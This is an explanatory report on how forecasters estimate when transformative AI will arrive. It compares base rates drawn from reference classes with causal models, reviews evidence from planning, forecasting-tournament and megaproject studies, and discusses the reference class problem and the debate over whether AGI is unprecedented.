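# Reference classes and causal models in forecasting transformative AI

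## Forecasting from the case and forecasting from similar cases

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No past event matches it closely, and forecasters approach it in two main ways. Some take what psychologists call an outside view, in which they look at roughly similar past events and count how often, or how soon, a given outcome followed. Others take what psychologists call an inside view, in which they work out where the drivers of AI progress (computing power, money, research effort) lead. The distinction comes from research on ordinary planning, and its best-known example is a project to write a school textbook.

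### The curriculum project

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman persuaded officials in Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum on judgment and decision making. He put together a team of experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, a dean at the Hebrew University and an expert in curriculum development. After about a year of Friday meetings, Kahneman writes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few sample lessons, and everyone thought the work was going well. He then asked each member to write down, privately, how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

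Next he asked Fox about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox could think of quite a few, and said about 40 percent of them had never finished. He could not recall any that finished in less than seven years or took more than ten. Kahneman, hoping for a reason to expect better from his own team, asked how it compared in skills and resources, and Fox put it slightly below average.

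Minutes earlier, Fox had written down an estimate in the same optimistic range as everyone else's. He knew the history of the other teams but had not thought to use it.

The team argued for a few minutes and then carried on as before. It finished the textbook eight years later, after Kahneman had left the project and the country. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

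This story supports only limited conclusions. Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman does not say how many teams he had in mind. In Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 version, Fox still puts the failure rate at 40 percent, but they then describe it as "an even chance of failure". Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast "a fluke" and says it should not count as evidence for the method. He does claim that a forecaster can use a well-chosen set of past cases to find roughly where the answer lies, and that a forecast from the particulars may be far off. In this case, the quickest project Fox could remember had taken nearly three times as long as the most pessimistic guess on the blackboard.

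Kahneman says the team went wrong by extrapolating from the two chapters it had already written. Those chapters were easier than the rest, and the team was probably at its most committed when it wrote them. The team also left no time for problems that nobody could have listed in advance. Divorces, illnesses and disputes with bureaucracies followed, and some of them stopped the work for long stretches.

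### Two kinds of information

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave a general account of what went wrong. *Intuitive Prediction* separates singular information, which is evidence about the particular case, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For a publisher guessing the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, while the sales figures of other novels are distributional information.

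A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster groups with the event in question, such as other novels or other curriculum teams. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class, such as Fox's 40 percent failure rate. An outside view is a forecast based on the outcomes in the reference class, and an inside view is a forecast based on a causal account of the particular case. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blame overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view, because it anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

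Kahneman and Tversky's explanation of why plans err on the side of optimism is partly arithmetic. A building goes up on time only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes and no freak weather. Each of these is unlikely, but the chance that at least one of them happens may be substantial. In an invented example with ten independent hazards, each with a 5 percent chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding them all is only about 60 percent (0.95^10). People who think through a plan step by step do not notice how these risks add up. A forecaster who asks how long such buildings usually take does not need to, because the completion times of past buildings already include delays from strikes and weather.

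None of this means throwing away what one knows about the case. Kahneman and Tversky treat the class average as a place to start, and they give a rule for how far to move away from it:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (case estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and what happened. The forecaster should give the class average if those predictions have been worthless (r = 0) and keep the case estimate if they have been perfect (r = 1). In the worked example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. He believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time, which converts to an r of about 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

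A companion formula gives the right range for a single case. Under standard statistical assumptions, it is the range for the whole class multiplied by √(1 − r²). With r at 0.4, that comes to 92 percent of the class's range, so a forecaster whose judgments are moderately useful should give a range only about 8 percent narrower than someone who knows only the category. Many of their students found this hard to believe.

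The 1977 report suggests this procedure as a way to improve practice, and states that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically. Researchers have since tested the use of base rates in forecasting experiments and tournaments on ordinary events.

### Events without a precedent

AI forecasters mostly ask about less ordinary events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, though definitions vary. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level. For example, it might assign a 10 percent chance by one year and a 50 percent chance by a later one. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Forecasters worry that advanced AI could cause one, and they also estimate the probability that it will.

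The outside view is hard to apply to AGI because there are no earlier AGI projects that ran to completion, and no set of civilizations that built such systems and either survived or didn't. In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky called some forecasts "essentially unique", giving as examples the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia. They wrote that because so little distributional information is available in such cases, the expert must rely exclusively on singular information.

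They do suggest a partial way around it, which is to forecast a different quantity. The costs of two inventions in unrelated fields are hard to compare, but the percentage by which each ran over budget may be comparable. AI forecasters have done something similar, for instance by treating AGI as one more ambitious research goal, but they disagree about which comparison is fair.

Such comparisons assume that the same sort of process produces each result, which is easy to miss in the textbook story. In *The Outside View's Domain*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has argued with users of the outside view for many years, points out that Kahneman's team faced much the same causes of delay as other teams writing textbooks, and that one year's Christmas shopping is much like the next year's. Past frequencies therefore carry over in these cases, but he doubts that they carry over between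 processes with very different internal workings. If AGI works differently from earlier technologies, even a large and tidy dataset of those technologies could mislead.

A less visible problem with the inside view is that nobody has been able to compare a causal model's predicted date for transformative AI with the actual date. A causal forecast can still be good without precedents. Engineers landed people on the Moon with no earlier crewed landings to count, because they had a sound theory of rockets and orbits and had tested much of the equipment on earlier flights. A forecaster can likewise check parts of a causal model of AI progress, such as its assumptions about the growth of computing power.

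Kahneman and Tversky's formula requires a value for r, which comes from a record of earlier predictions and their outcomes. No one has that record for the arrival of AGI. Kahneman and Tversky allow forecasters to guess at r, but warn that people tend to overrate their own foresight because they remember the striking occasions when their first impressions came true.

Lack of feedback also affects how sure people feel. When people give a range that they are 98 percent sure contains the true value, the truth should fall outside it about 2 percent of the time. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, it typically fell outside more than 25 percent of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, which Kahneman and Tversky attribute to repetition and prompt feedback. Someone forecasting AGI has almost no access to either. A detailed causal story about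 AGI may well be correct, but the confidence it gives a forecaster is a poor guide to whether it is.

### A quarrel over the words

People who forecast AI took up these terms with enthusiasm and began using them to mean more things. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had written a long summary of the research on forecasting and urged others to use the outside view more. Two years later he changed his mind about the phrase. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) quotes someone who had argued that any attempt to understand an AGI takeoff (the rapid rise of AI past human level) must rely on the outside view, since nobody has ever seen one. He thought the opposite, because the outside view needs a long record of past takeoffs to work well.

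His complaint is that people had come to use the phrase for almost anything. Besides counting cases in a reference class, he had heard it applied to the following:

- carrying a trend forward
- averaging several methods with weights chosen by intuition
- nudging an estimate to offset a suspected bias
- deferring to surveys, markets or conventional wisdom
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
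- stating a low prior that comes from nothing but a hunch

The meaning of "inside view" had broadened in much the same way, and people labeled several practices "inside view" or "outside view" depending on small differences in how they were done.

| Practice | Called "outside view" | Called "inside view" |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating a trend | The forecaster simply continues the trend | The forecaster also argues that this trend is the right one to continue |
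| Deferring to others | To a large group, such as surveyed experts | To a few trusted people |
| Using intuition | A sense that events of this sort are rare | A detailed imagining of how events would go |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines | Yes | Yes |

People apply the labels "inside view" and "outside view" relative to whatever else is under discussion, so the same forecast can receive either one. Cotra's model, which estimates when there will be enough computing power to train transformative AI, looks like an inside view next to a plain extrapolation of economic growth and like an outside view next to the opinion of an AI company's chief executive.

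Kokotajlo's more serious charge, beyond ambiguity, is that the looser practices rely on the reputation of reference class forecasting. He argues that the research behind the outside view's reputation was about base rates, and that it doesn't support relying on a feeling that some claim is weird. His clearest example is correcting for bias. Suppose a forecaster suspects that people around him favor early dates for AGI, so he moves his own estimate later "on the outside view". He has chosen the size of the move by intuition, and he hasn't asked what other biases might push the opposite way. In the original research, the team had a number from the reference class to move toward, Fox's figure of seven to ten years.

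Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class. That figure is an impression, and he compiled his lists from what he calls fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is. He thinks each of the practices has its place, but he wants people to drop both terms and say which practice they mean.

Yudkowsky, commenting under Kokotajlo's post, doubted that a new name would help. He thought people would keep picking whichever past cases gave the answer they wanted and calling the result reference class forecasting. He proposed that if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should say so. Another commenter replied that this is a matter of degree, because even expecting this year's Christmas shopping to resemble the last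 ten years' requires judgment, though a much easier judgment than any about AI.

Others defended the old terms. One commenter had rarely seen the confusion in practice, because people who mention an outside view usually say which trend or experts they mean. He defined the term broadly, as statistical reasoning that doesn't use a causal model of the thing being predicted. Most items on Kokotajlo's list fit this definition. Deference relies on experts' track records, for example, and distrust of strange claims relies on how often such claims turn out to be wrong. The only change he proposed was to say "an" outside view, because "the" outside view suggests that there is just one.

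A reviewer of Kokotajlo's post held a similar view. The reviewer thought that the practices on the outside list rely on patterns and those on the inside list on mechanisms, and that tracking this difference helps readers see what an argument is meant to do. The reviewer did not think that calling an argument an outside view made it scientific or better than its rival, and agreed that people had used the label to overstate the strength of at least one well-known AI forecast.

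That last concession narrows the disagreement considerably. Reasoning from patterns differs from reasoning from mechanisms, and it is useful to have words for both. But the evidence in favor of base rates comes from cases where forecasters had a reference class and could count the outcomes. Even the commenter who defended the broad definition accepted that this evidence is weaker for questions less like those the researchers asked. Reference classes for AI contain few cases to begin with, so a loose label makes it hard to tell whether a forecaster has counted any outcomes.

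This report therefore uses "outside view" in the strict sense, to mean a forecast from the frequency of outcomes in a stated class of similar past cases. An inside view is a forecast from a causal account of the particular case, and a causal model is such an account made explicit, with parameters that yield a forecast. Trend extrapolation means carrying a measured series forward, assuming that its past pattern holds. It is treated as a separate term, partly because writers have never agreed on how to classify it. A book review quoted in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* lists it among the tools of the inside view, while many AI forecasters count it as an outside view. Deference and intuition are also treated as separate terms. A prior is the probability someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and it may come from a reference class, a model or a hunch. Where an author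 uses "outside view" more broadly, this report identifies the practice meant.

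## Evidence that base rates improve forecasts of ordinary events

Since Kahneman and Tversky gave their advice in 1977, researchers have studied students' deadlines, political forecasting tournaments, disputes between organizations, and the budgets of large construction projects. People who consulted past cases mostly made better forecasts. In some studies, though, the only improvement was that they stopped being too optimistic. In others, they had learned several techniques at once, so it is hard to say how much the base rates contributed.

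### Students and their deadlines

People commit the planning fallacy when they believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured it in five studies of university students. In the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing honors theses and asked when each would submit. On average, the students predicted they would submit in 33.9 days but took 55.5, excluding four who still had not submitted two semesters later. Only 30 percent submitted by the date they had predicted. The students had also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half submitted by that date.

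Their predictions were still very informative. Students who predicted later dates did finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. They knew a good deal about their own theses, and their main error was underestimating the time they needed by three weeks. A forecaster could have corrected this error using a record of how late earlier students had been, without knowing anything about the theses.

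In another of the studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3 percent were about problems that might come up, and 7 percent were about past assignments.

Buehler and his co-authors then tested whether thinking about the past would help. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, due in one or two weeks, and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group only predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, the second group recalled when they had finished similar assignments. The third group did that too, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed their usual habits, and described how they might finish on that date.

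| | Prediction only | Recalled the past | Recalled and applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average error in days, early or late | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Recalling when they had finished past work barely changed the students' predictions by itself. Applying those memories to the prediction removed the optimism on average, because some students now guessed too late and offset those who still guessed too early, but the typical prediction was as far from the truth as before. Relying on the base rate alone would have been much too pessimistic, since the students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline and this time finished several days early. Buehler and colleagues concluded that they did not yet have compelling evidence that people can use memories of their own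 performance to make more accurate predictions.

In the last study, other students predicted when members of the prediction-only group would finish the tutorial. Nearly half of these observers mentioned the person's past record, while almost none of the people doing the work had mentioned their own. The observers made the opposite mistake to the planning fallacy, expecting the tutorial to take 8.5 days on average when it took 6.8.

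*Backward planning*, a paper on another possible remedy, reviews later studies that found people underestimate how long many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks will take. The bias is therefore well established, but the student experiments leave open whether base rates make individual predictions more accurate.

### Training forecasters for a tournament

Better evidence on accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Its sponsor was IARPA, a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services. Five university groups competed to predict world events, and one of them, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments on its volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) covers the first two years. The volunteers gave probabilities for 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi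 would leave office before January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

The project scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens (0.1² + 0.1²) and 1.62 if it doesn't (0.9² + 0.9²).

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to probability training, scenario training or no training. The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average estimates from several sources, extrapolate trends and watch for overconfidence. The scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures and look for the main causes. People with probability training did best and people with no training did worst. Among volunteers working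 alone, forecasts made in a question's first week had an average error score of 0.40 with probability training and 0.44 without.

The project continued the training experiment for four years, and each year trained forecasters beat untrained ones by 6 to 12 percent. The gain was modest, but large for less than an hour of instruction, and it lasted through tournaments that ran for most of a year.

It is less clear that reference classes produced the improvement. The project's four-year analysis, which counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions, found that scenario training worked about as well as probability training in the first year, improving forecasts by 11 percent and 10 percent respectively. Scenario training is closer to an inside view, so this result supports teaching people to forecast carefully more than it supports using base rates in particular. The project merged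 the two courses from the second year, so their effects after that cannot be separated.

The project did collect some evidence on reference classes, which it called comparison classes. In the fourth year, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes for which of ten principles they had used. They wrote 6,714 explanations and ticked "comparison classes" for 580 of them. The forecasts behind those 580 explanations had the lowest average error of any group, at 0.17 on a standardized version of the Brier score. The average was 0.37 for forecasts where trained forecasters ticked nothing and 0.49 for forecasts that untrained forecasters explained.

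This difference is large, but it is a correlation. The standardized score adjusts for differences in question difficulty, but not for the possibility that better forecasters were more likely to think of a comparison class or to tick the box. The researchers also warned against concluding that the other principles had played no role.

Mellers and colleagues also describe a question on which starting from the base rate went badly. In September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the chance that government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Such events had happened in roughly 20 percent of four-month periods. The best forecasters started near that figure and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse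 than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

The 20 percent forecast may still have been right, since one in five such events happens. One question isn't enough to tell, but the tournament was informative because it had nearly two hundred in its first two years.

### Analogies for conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested a method for cases where an expert can think of only a few precedents. They sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising those that had already happened. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile bid for a telephone company, and a standoff between two countries over a dam. For each conflict, experts listed similar ones, rated their similarity from 0 to 10, and matched their outcomes to a list of possible outcomes for the described conflict. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome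 of the most similar conflict as that expert's forecast.

These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for experts who used their unaided judgment and 28 percent for picking at random. Accuracy reached 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though that figure comes from only 23 forecasts. The journal version, Green and Armstrong (2007), gives the same main figures.

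Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the results varied widely. Analogies raised accuracy from 50 to 92 percent for the dam conflict but lowered it from 73 to 57 percent for the nurses' conflict. The researchers also did not assign experts to methods at random, and they counted a forecast as unaided if the expert had been asked to use analogies but could not think of any.

Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of combining all 210 analogies instead of using each expert's closest one, and accuracy fell to about 40 percent. The sample is too small to make much of the drop, but the result is awkward as evidence for base rates, because an outside view works by counting cases and here the closest analogy alone did at least as well. The study mostly supports having experts think about precedents in an orderly way.

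### Budgets for large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects run over budget, turned the outside view into a routine that a government department can follow. He and two colleagues had found average cost overruns of 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads, as *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) recounts. His method, reference class forecasting, uses the whole spread of overruns as well as the average. It has three steps:

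1. Choose a class of completed projects similar to the planned one.
2. Work out how far each went over its estimate, and put the overruns in order.
3. Decide what risk of an overrun is acceptable, and add the percentage (the "uplift") that would have kept the rest of the past projects within budget.

Suppose ten past bridges had cost overruns of −5, 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 45, 60 and 100 percent, and engineers estimate a new bridge at $200 million. Five bridges had overruns of 15 percent or less, so a planner who accepts a 50 percent risk of exceeding the budget adds 15 percent and budgets $230 million. Eight had overruns of 45 percent or less, so a planner who accepts only a 20 percent risk budgets $290 million. In general, if F(u) is the share of past projects with an overrun of at most u, the planner chooses the u at which F(u) equals 1 minus the accepted risk.

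Flyvbjerg's method keeps the engineers' estimate of what the bridge should cost and corrects it for the typical error in estimates for past bridges. The students' estimates for their theses needed the same sort of correction.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the method's first practical use, for Britain's Department for Transport. Later reports applied it elsewhere. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) used data on 245 dams, *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) on 274 hydroelectric projects, and *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) on 216 nuclear projects. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) explains that an organization with many projects can often accept a 50 percent risk of overrun on each, because savings on some offset overruns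 on others. The owner of a single large project usually wants the risk nearer 20 percent.

| Reference class | Uplift at 50% risk | At 20% risk | At 10% risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, Britain | 15% | – | 45% | *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* |
| Roads, Hong Kong | 13% | 44% | – | *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 68% | *Should we build more large dams?*; *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* |
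| Large dams | – | 99% | – | *Should we build more large dams?* |
| Hydroelectric projects | about 40% | 104% | – | *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* |
| Nuclear projects | 67% | 202% | – | *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* |

The dam and hydroelectric figures nearly agree, which is reassuring, because a planner could reasonably have chosen either class.

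These numbers show how far past budgets fell short, but not whether adding an uplift brings new budgets closer to the final cost. Testing that requires following projects that used the method and comparing them with similar projects that didn't, because a bigger budget could itself encourage managers to spend more.

*The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* lists Britain, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the places that have used the method, and quotes Kahneman calling it "the single most important piece of advice" for improving forecasts. This adoption and endorsement help explain the outside view's reputation, but they don't measure its accuracy.

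Some of the errors that the uplifts correct may have been deliberate. In *Delusions of Success*, a reply to an article by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, Flyvbjerg (2003) objected that they had underrated deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get projects approved. He and his colleagues had compared technical, economic, psychological and political explanations for the errors in transport forecasts, and the political explanation fit best. An uplift can offset a dishonest estimate as well as a naive one. But if many of the estimates were dishonest, the overruns are weaker evidence that honest people go wrong when they reason from the details of a case.

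### Planners who think their project is unique

People who resist reference classes often say that nothing like their project has happened before. In 2014 Flyvbjerg named planners' tendency to see their projects as singular "uniqueness bias". *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) traces it to large projects' frequent use of new technologies and designs, which makes managers think they have nothing to learn from earlier work. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) adds that people confuse local novelty with global novelty, since a project may be the first of its kind in California even though other places have built many.

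Both papers cite research on IT projects, which found that managers who saw their project as unique performed significantly worse than other managers. Flyvbjerg attributes this to the managers' failure to learn from others. But some of the projects may really have been unusual, and unusual projects may be harder. In that case the managers would have been partly right, and the difficulty of their projects would explain the poor results.

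It is easy to make the same accusation against anyone who says that no base rate applies to AI, but the accuser has to show that the project is less unusual than its planners believe. This is simple for a railway, which can be compared with other railways, but how unusual transformative AI is remains the point in dispute.

### Whether the evidence carries over to AI

The case for using base rates to forecast transformative AI usually rests on three premises: that people who used base rates made more accurate forecasts of ordinary events, that the base rates made them more accurate, and that forecasting AI is similar enough for base rates to help there too.

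The tournament supports the claim about accuracy well, since it used random assignment and scored real forecasts. The student experiments support only the claim that applying past experience can remove a bias whose direction is already known, which is not the case for AI forecasts. Employees of an AI company who predict when their own system will be ready are like the students predicting when they would finish their theses, and may well be too optimistic. But most people who forecast AI are predicting other people's work, and when Buehler and colleagues had students do this, the students predicted dates that were too late. So the planning fallacy is not a good reason to move every AI forecast toward later dates.

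Base rates plausibly explain the improvement, but this is unproven. The tournament's forecasters learned to use them along with other principles, and the project's researchers said that further experiments would need to test each principle separately to find out which ones work.

The claim of similarity is the weakest of the three. The settings in which base rates have helped share several features that transformative AI lacks:

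- Completed cases were plentiful. The dam study had 245, while transformative AI has at most two rough precedents, the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- The forecasts were short-term. A typical tournament question closed within months, while forecasts of transformative AI often look decades ahead.
- Forecasters learned the outcomes. The tournament's volunteers could see their scores and improve, and a bad result on one question did not matter much. Transformative AI would arrive once, and its arrival would say little about whether someone who had given it a 20 percent chance had been right to.

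The difference in time span matters a good deal even within the tournament, where being a few months closer to the outcome helped more than probability training did. In the first year, untrained people working alone averaged 0.31 on forecasts made in a question's last week, while people with probability training averaged 0.40 on forecasts made in the first week (lower scores are better).

Some of the tournament's questions were about events that skeptics also called unique, such as Greece leaving the eurozone or Russia intervening in the Syrian civil war. The project's researchers took their results as evidence that an outside view helps even there. This is the best argument on the other side, and a fair one against anyone who rejects base rates whenever an event has new features. But debt crises and military interventions are familiar kinds of events with long records, and forecasters only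 had to estimate what would happen over the following months.

Some questions about AI concern ordinary events, such as whether a data center will open on time. A forecaster can look up how late other data centers were, and the evidence from construction projects applies fairly directly. For the arrival of transformative AI, the same evidence gives a reason to look for past cases before trusting a scenario, but it doesn't show which cases to use. Even in construction, that choice can change a budget substantially. A planner who accepts a 20 percent risk of overrun adds 202 percent to the budget for a nuclear waste store if they class it with other nuclear projects, but 57 percent if they class it with railways.

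## How a reference class is chosen

A planner who can compare a nuclear waste store with either railways or other nuclear projects faces what philosophers call the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes, and an outcome usually has a different frequency in each. The English logician John Venn described the problem in 1866, and in the 20th century the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a well-known rule for handling it.

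### One event, many frequencies

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 50-year-old man who smokes and runs regularly is to die within ten years. In its records (the figures are invented), 6 percent of all 50-year-old men died within ten years, compared with 12 percent of those who smoked and 3 percent of those who ran regularly. All three percentages are accurate. More records of the same kinds would make them more precise, but the insurer still wouldn't know which one to use for this man.

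Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that a form of the problem also arises for people who treat probability as a degree of belief, not just for those who define it as frequency. They still have to decide which facts about the man should set their degree of belief, and so have to choose between the smokers and the runners. Hájek finds variants of the problem in the other main interpretations too, including the one that treats probability as a physical tendency. Some accounts of probability escape it, such as the view that any degrees of belief are acceptable if they are consistent with one another. He objects that these accounts leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions.

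*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open which objective considerations ought to constrain it. A forecaster who gives AGI a 20 percent chance by some date therefore can't avoid the reference class problem by saying that the number is only a personal belief.

### Rules for choosing

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. If the insurer has records of thousands of 50-year-old men who both smoke and run, it should use those instead of the broader figures. But if it has no records of men who do both, the class of smokers and the class of runners are equally good candidates, with very different death rates. The rule also depends on what counts as reliable, because each further detail, such as the man's job or town, leaves fewer men in the class,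 until he is the only one in it.

The narrowest reference class for AGI, earlier projects that built it, is empty. Forecasters therefore have to use a wider class, such as ambitious research goals, important technologies or jumps in economic growth. None of these is simply a narrower version of another, so forecasters cannot use Reichenbach's rule to choose among them.

Another approach is to keep splitting the class until no further split changes the frequency. The insurer has to split the 50-year-olds by smoking, which changes the death rate, but not by eye color, which would presumably leave the rate at 6 percent in every group.

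Forecasters would like a class that meets this requirement, but according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, nobody can find or even verify one with finite data and computation, because the requirement covers every possible way of dividing the data. In small samples, some split will nearly always change the frequency by luck. If 3 of 10 research projects succeeded, a determined forecaster can find a feature that those 3 share and most of the other 7 lack.

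A forecaster can also refuse to choose, and average several classes with more weight on the more similar ones:

estimate = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here each p is the frequency in one class and each w is that class's similarity to the new case. An insurer who thinks the man is three times as similar to the smokers as to the runners gets (3 × 12 + 1 × 3)/4, or about 10 percent. With the weights reversed, the answer is about 5 percent. The insurer can't determine the weights from the records. An average also can't fall outside the range of the class rates, although the true rate can. If running were dangerous for smokers, men who did both might die at a rate of 15 percent. In Green and Armstrong's study of conflicts, combining all the analogies worked no better than using the closest one.

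The problem is easier for someone who makes many predictions at once than for someone forecasting an individual case, such as the arrival of AGI. An insurer with a million policies can compare predicted and actual deaths in each group and correct its predictions where the two differ. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small across many predictions like these, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

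### Closeness and sample size

A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but usually has fewer members. Suppose a broad class of research projects has a success rate of 20 percent, and a narrow class within it has 3 successes in 4 cases. The forecaster could estimate 20 percent, which gives the most similar projects no extra weight, or 75 percent, which relies on only four projects.

A common compromise is to treat the broad rate as if it were a number of earlier cases and add the narrow class's real ones. If the broad rate counts as ten earlier cases, 2 of them are successes, and the estimate is (3 + 2)/(4 + 10), or 36 percent. In general:

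estimate = (s + m × b) / (n + m)

The narrow class has s successes in n cases, b is the broad rate, and m is the number of assumed cases. This is Kahneman and Tversky's correction with n/(n + m) in place of r. The forecaster starts at the broad rate and moves that fraction of the way to the narrow one. With four real cases and ten assumed ones, the estimate moves 4/14, or 29 percent, of the way from 20 to 75.

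The answer depends heavily on m:

| Assumed earlier cases (m) | Calculation | Estimate | Typical gap between a narrow class's true rate and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 75% | – |
| 2 | 3.4/6 | 57% | 23 points |
| 5 | 4/9 | 44% | 16 points |
| 10 | 5/14 | 36% | 12 points |
| 20 | 7/24 | 29% | 9 points |
| 50 | 13/54 | 24% | 6 points |
| 100 | 23/104 | 22% | 4 points |

The last column helps interpret m, which reflects how much a forecaster thinks true success rates differ among the narrow classes within a broad one. If those rates follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is √(b(1 − b)/(m + 1)). Choosing ten assumed cases therefore means believing that narrow classes of this sort typically differ from the broad rate by about 12 percentage points. A forecaster who thinks the narrow classes are all much alike should choose a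 large m and stay near 20 percent.

With enough data, a forecaster can estimate m roughly from the spread of success rates across narrow classes, for example when the broad class splits into fifty narrow ones with a few dozen projects each. More cases in the narrow class also make the choice of m matter less. With 30 successes in 40 cases and the same ten assumed cases, the estimate is 64 percent. Neither option is available for AGI, where the narrow classes have a handful of members and m is a guess.

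The formula also applies only if the forecaster picked the narrow class without looking at its results. If the class's true success rate were 20 percent, 3 or more successes in 4 cases would happen by luck less than 3 percent of the time, so that record would be good evidence of a higher rate if the forecaster had examined only this class. But if the forecaster looked through 20 separate classes of four projects, all with a true rate of 20 percent, the chance that at least one would show 3 or more successes is about 42 percent. If the forecaster then presents only that class, its record is weak evidence of a higher rate, and readers can't tell how many other classes were dropped.

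### An event that only looks unique

Psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, thinks people give up on reference classes too early. One of his examples is the 2015 standoff between a new Greek government and its creditors, which many observers expected to end with Greece leaving the eurozone ("Grexit"). In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) include a Greek exit among events that appear to have no reference class, because no country had left the euro before. They note that many writers have doubted whether such events can have probabilities. Others reply that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it has a reference class depends on how one defines the class.

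Tetlock advises asking how often things of this sort happen in situations of this sort, and for Grexit that question has several reasonable answers. No country had ever left the euro, but countries had left other currency unions many times, as the Czech Republic and Slovakia did in 1993 and former Soviet republics did when they gave up the ruble. Governments in a standoff over their debts form another class, and many of them reach a deal once the alternative looks worse.

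These classes suggest different forecasts. The currency unions show that leaving is possible, but several broke up along with the country that had run them, which was not Greece's situation. The debt standoffs draw attention to what both sides stood to lose. Greece reached a deal that summer and kept the euro. One outcome can't show which class was best, but a forecaster who had looked at all of them would have had reason to doubt that exit was either impossible or certain.

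The project's training told volunteers to work this way, considering several reference classes before anything specific to the event.

Grexit seemed unique mainly because its description was so specific. Described without the names, it was a dispute among governments, banks and voters, who had had many such disputes before. Forecasters of AI disagree about whether AGI would still look unprecedented under a more general description.

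### The dispute over the Singularity

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an October 2005 mailing list debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view of when it will arrive. He thought an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from one unchanging source. He added that people who use looser analogies tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be.

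Hanson replied in the same exchange that there are many ways to make useful comparisons without such a strict condition. He suggested grouping Yudkowsky's claim with other occasions when someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it. Flyvbjerg's idea of uniqueness bias likewise treats claims to have no reference class as a reference class.

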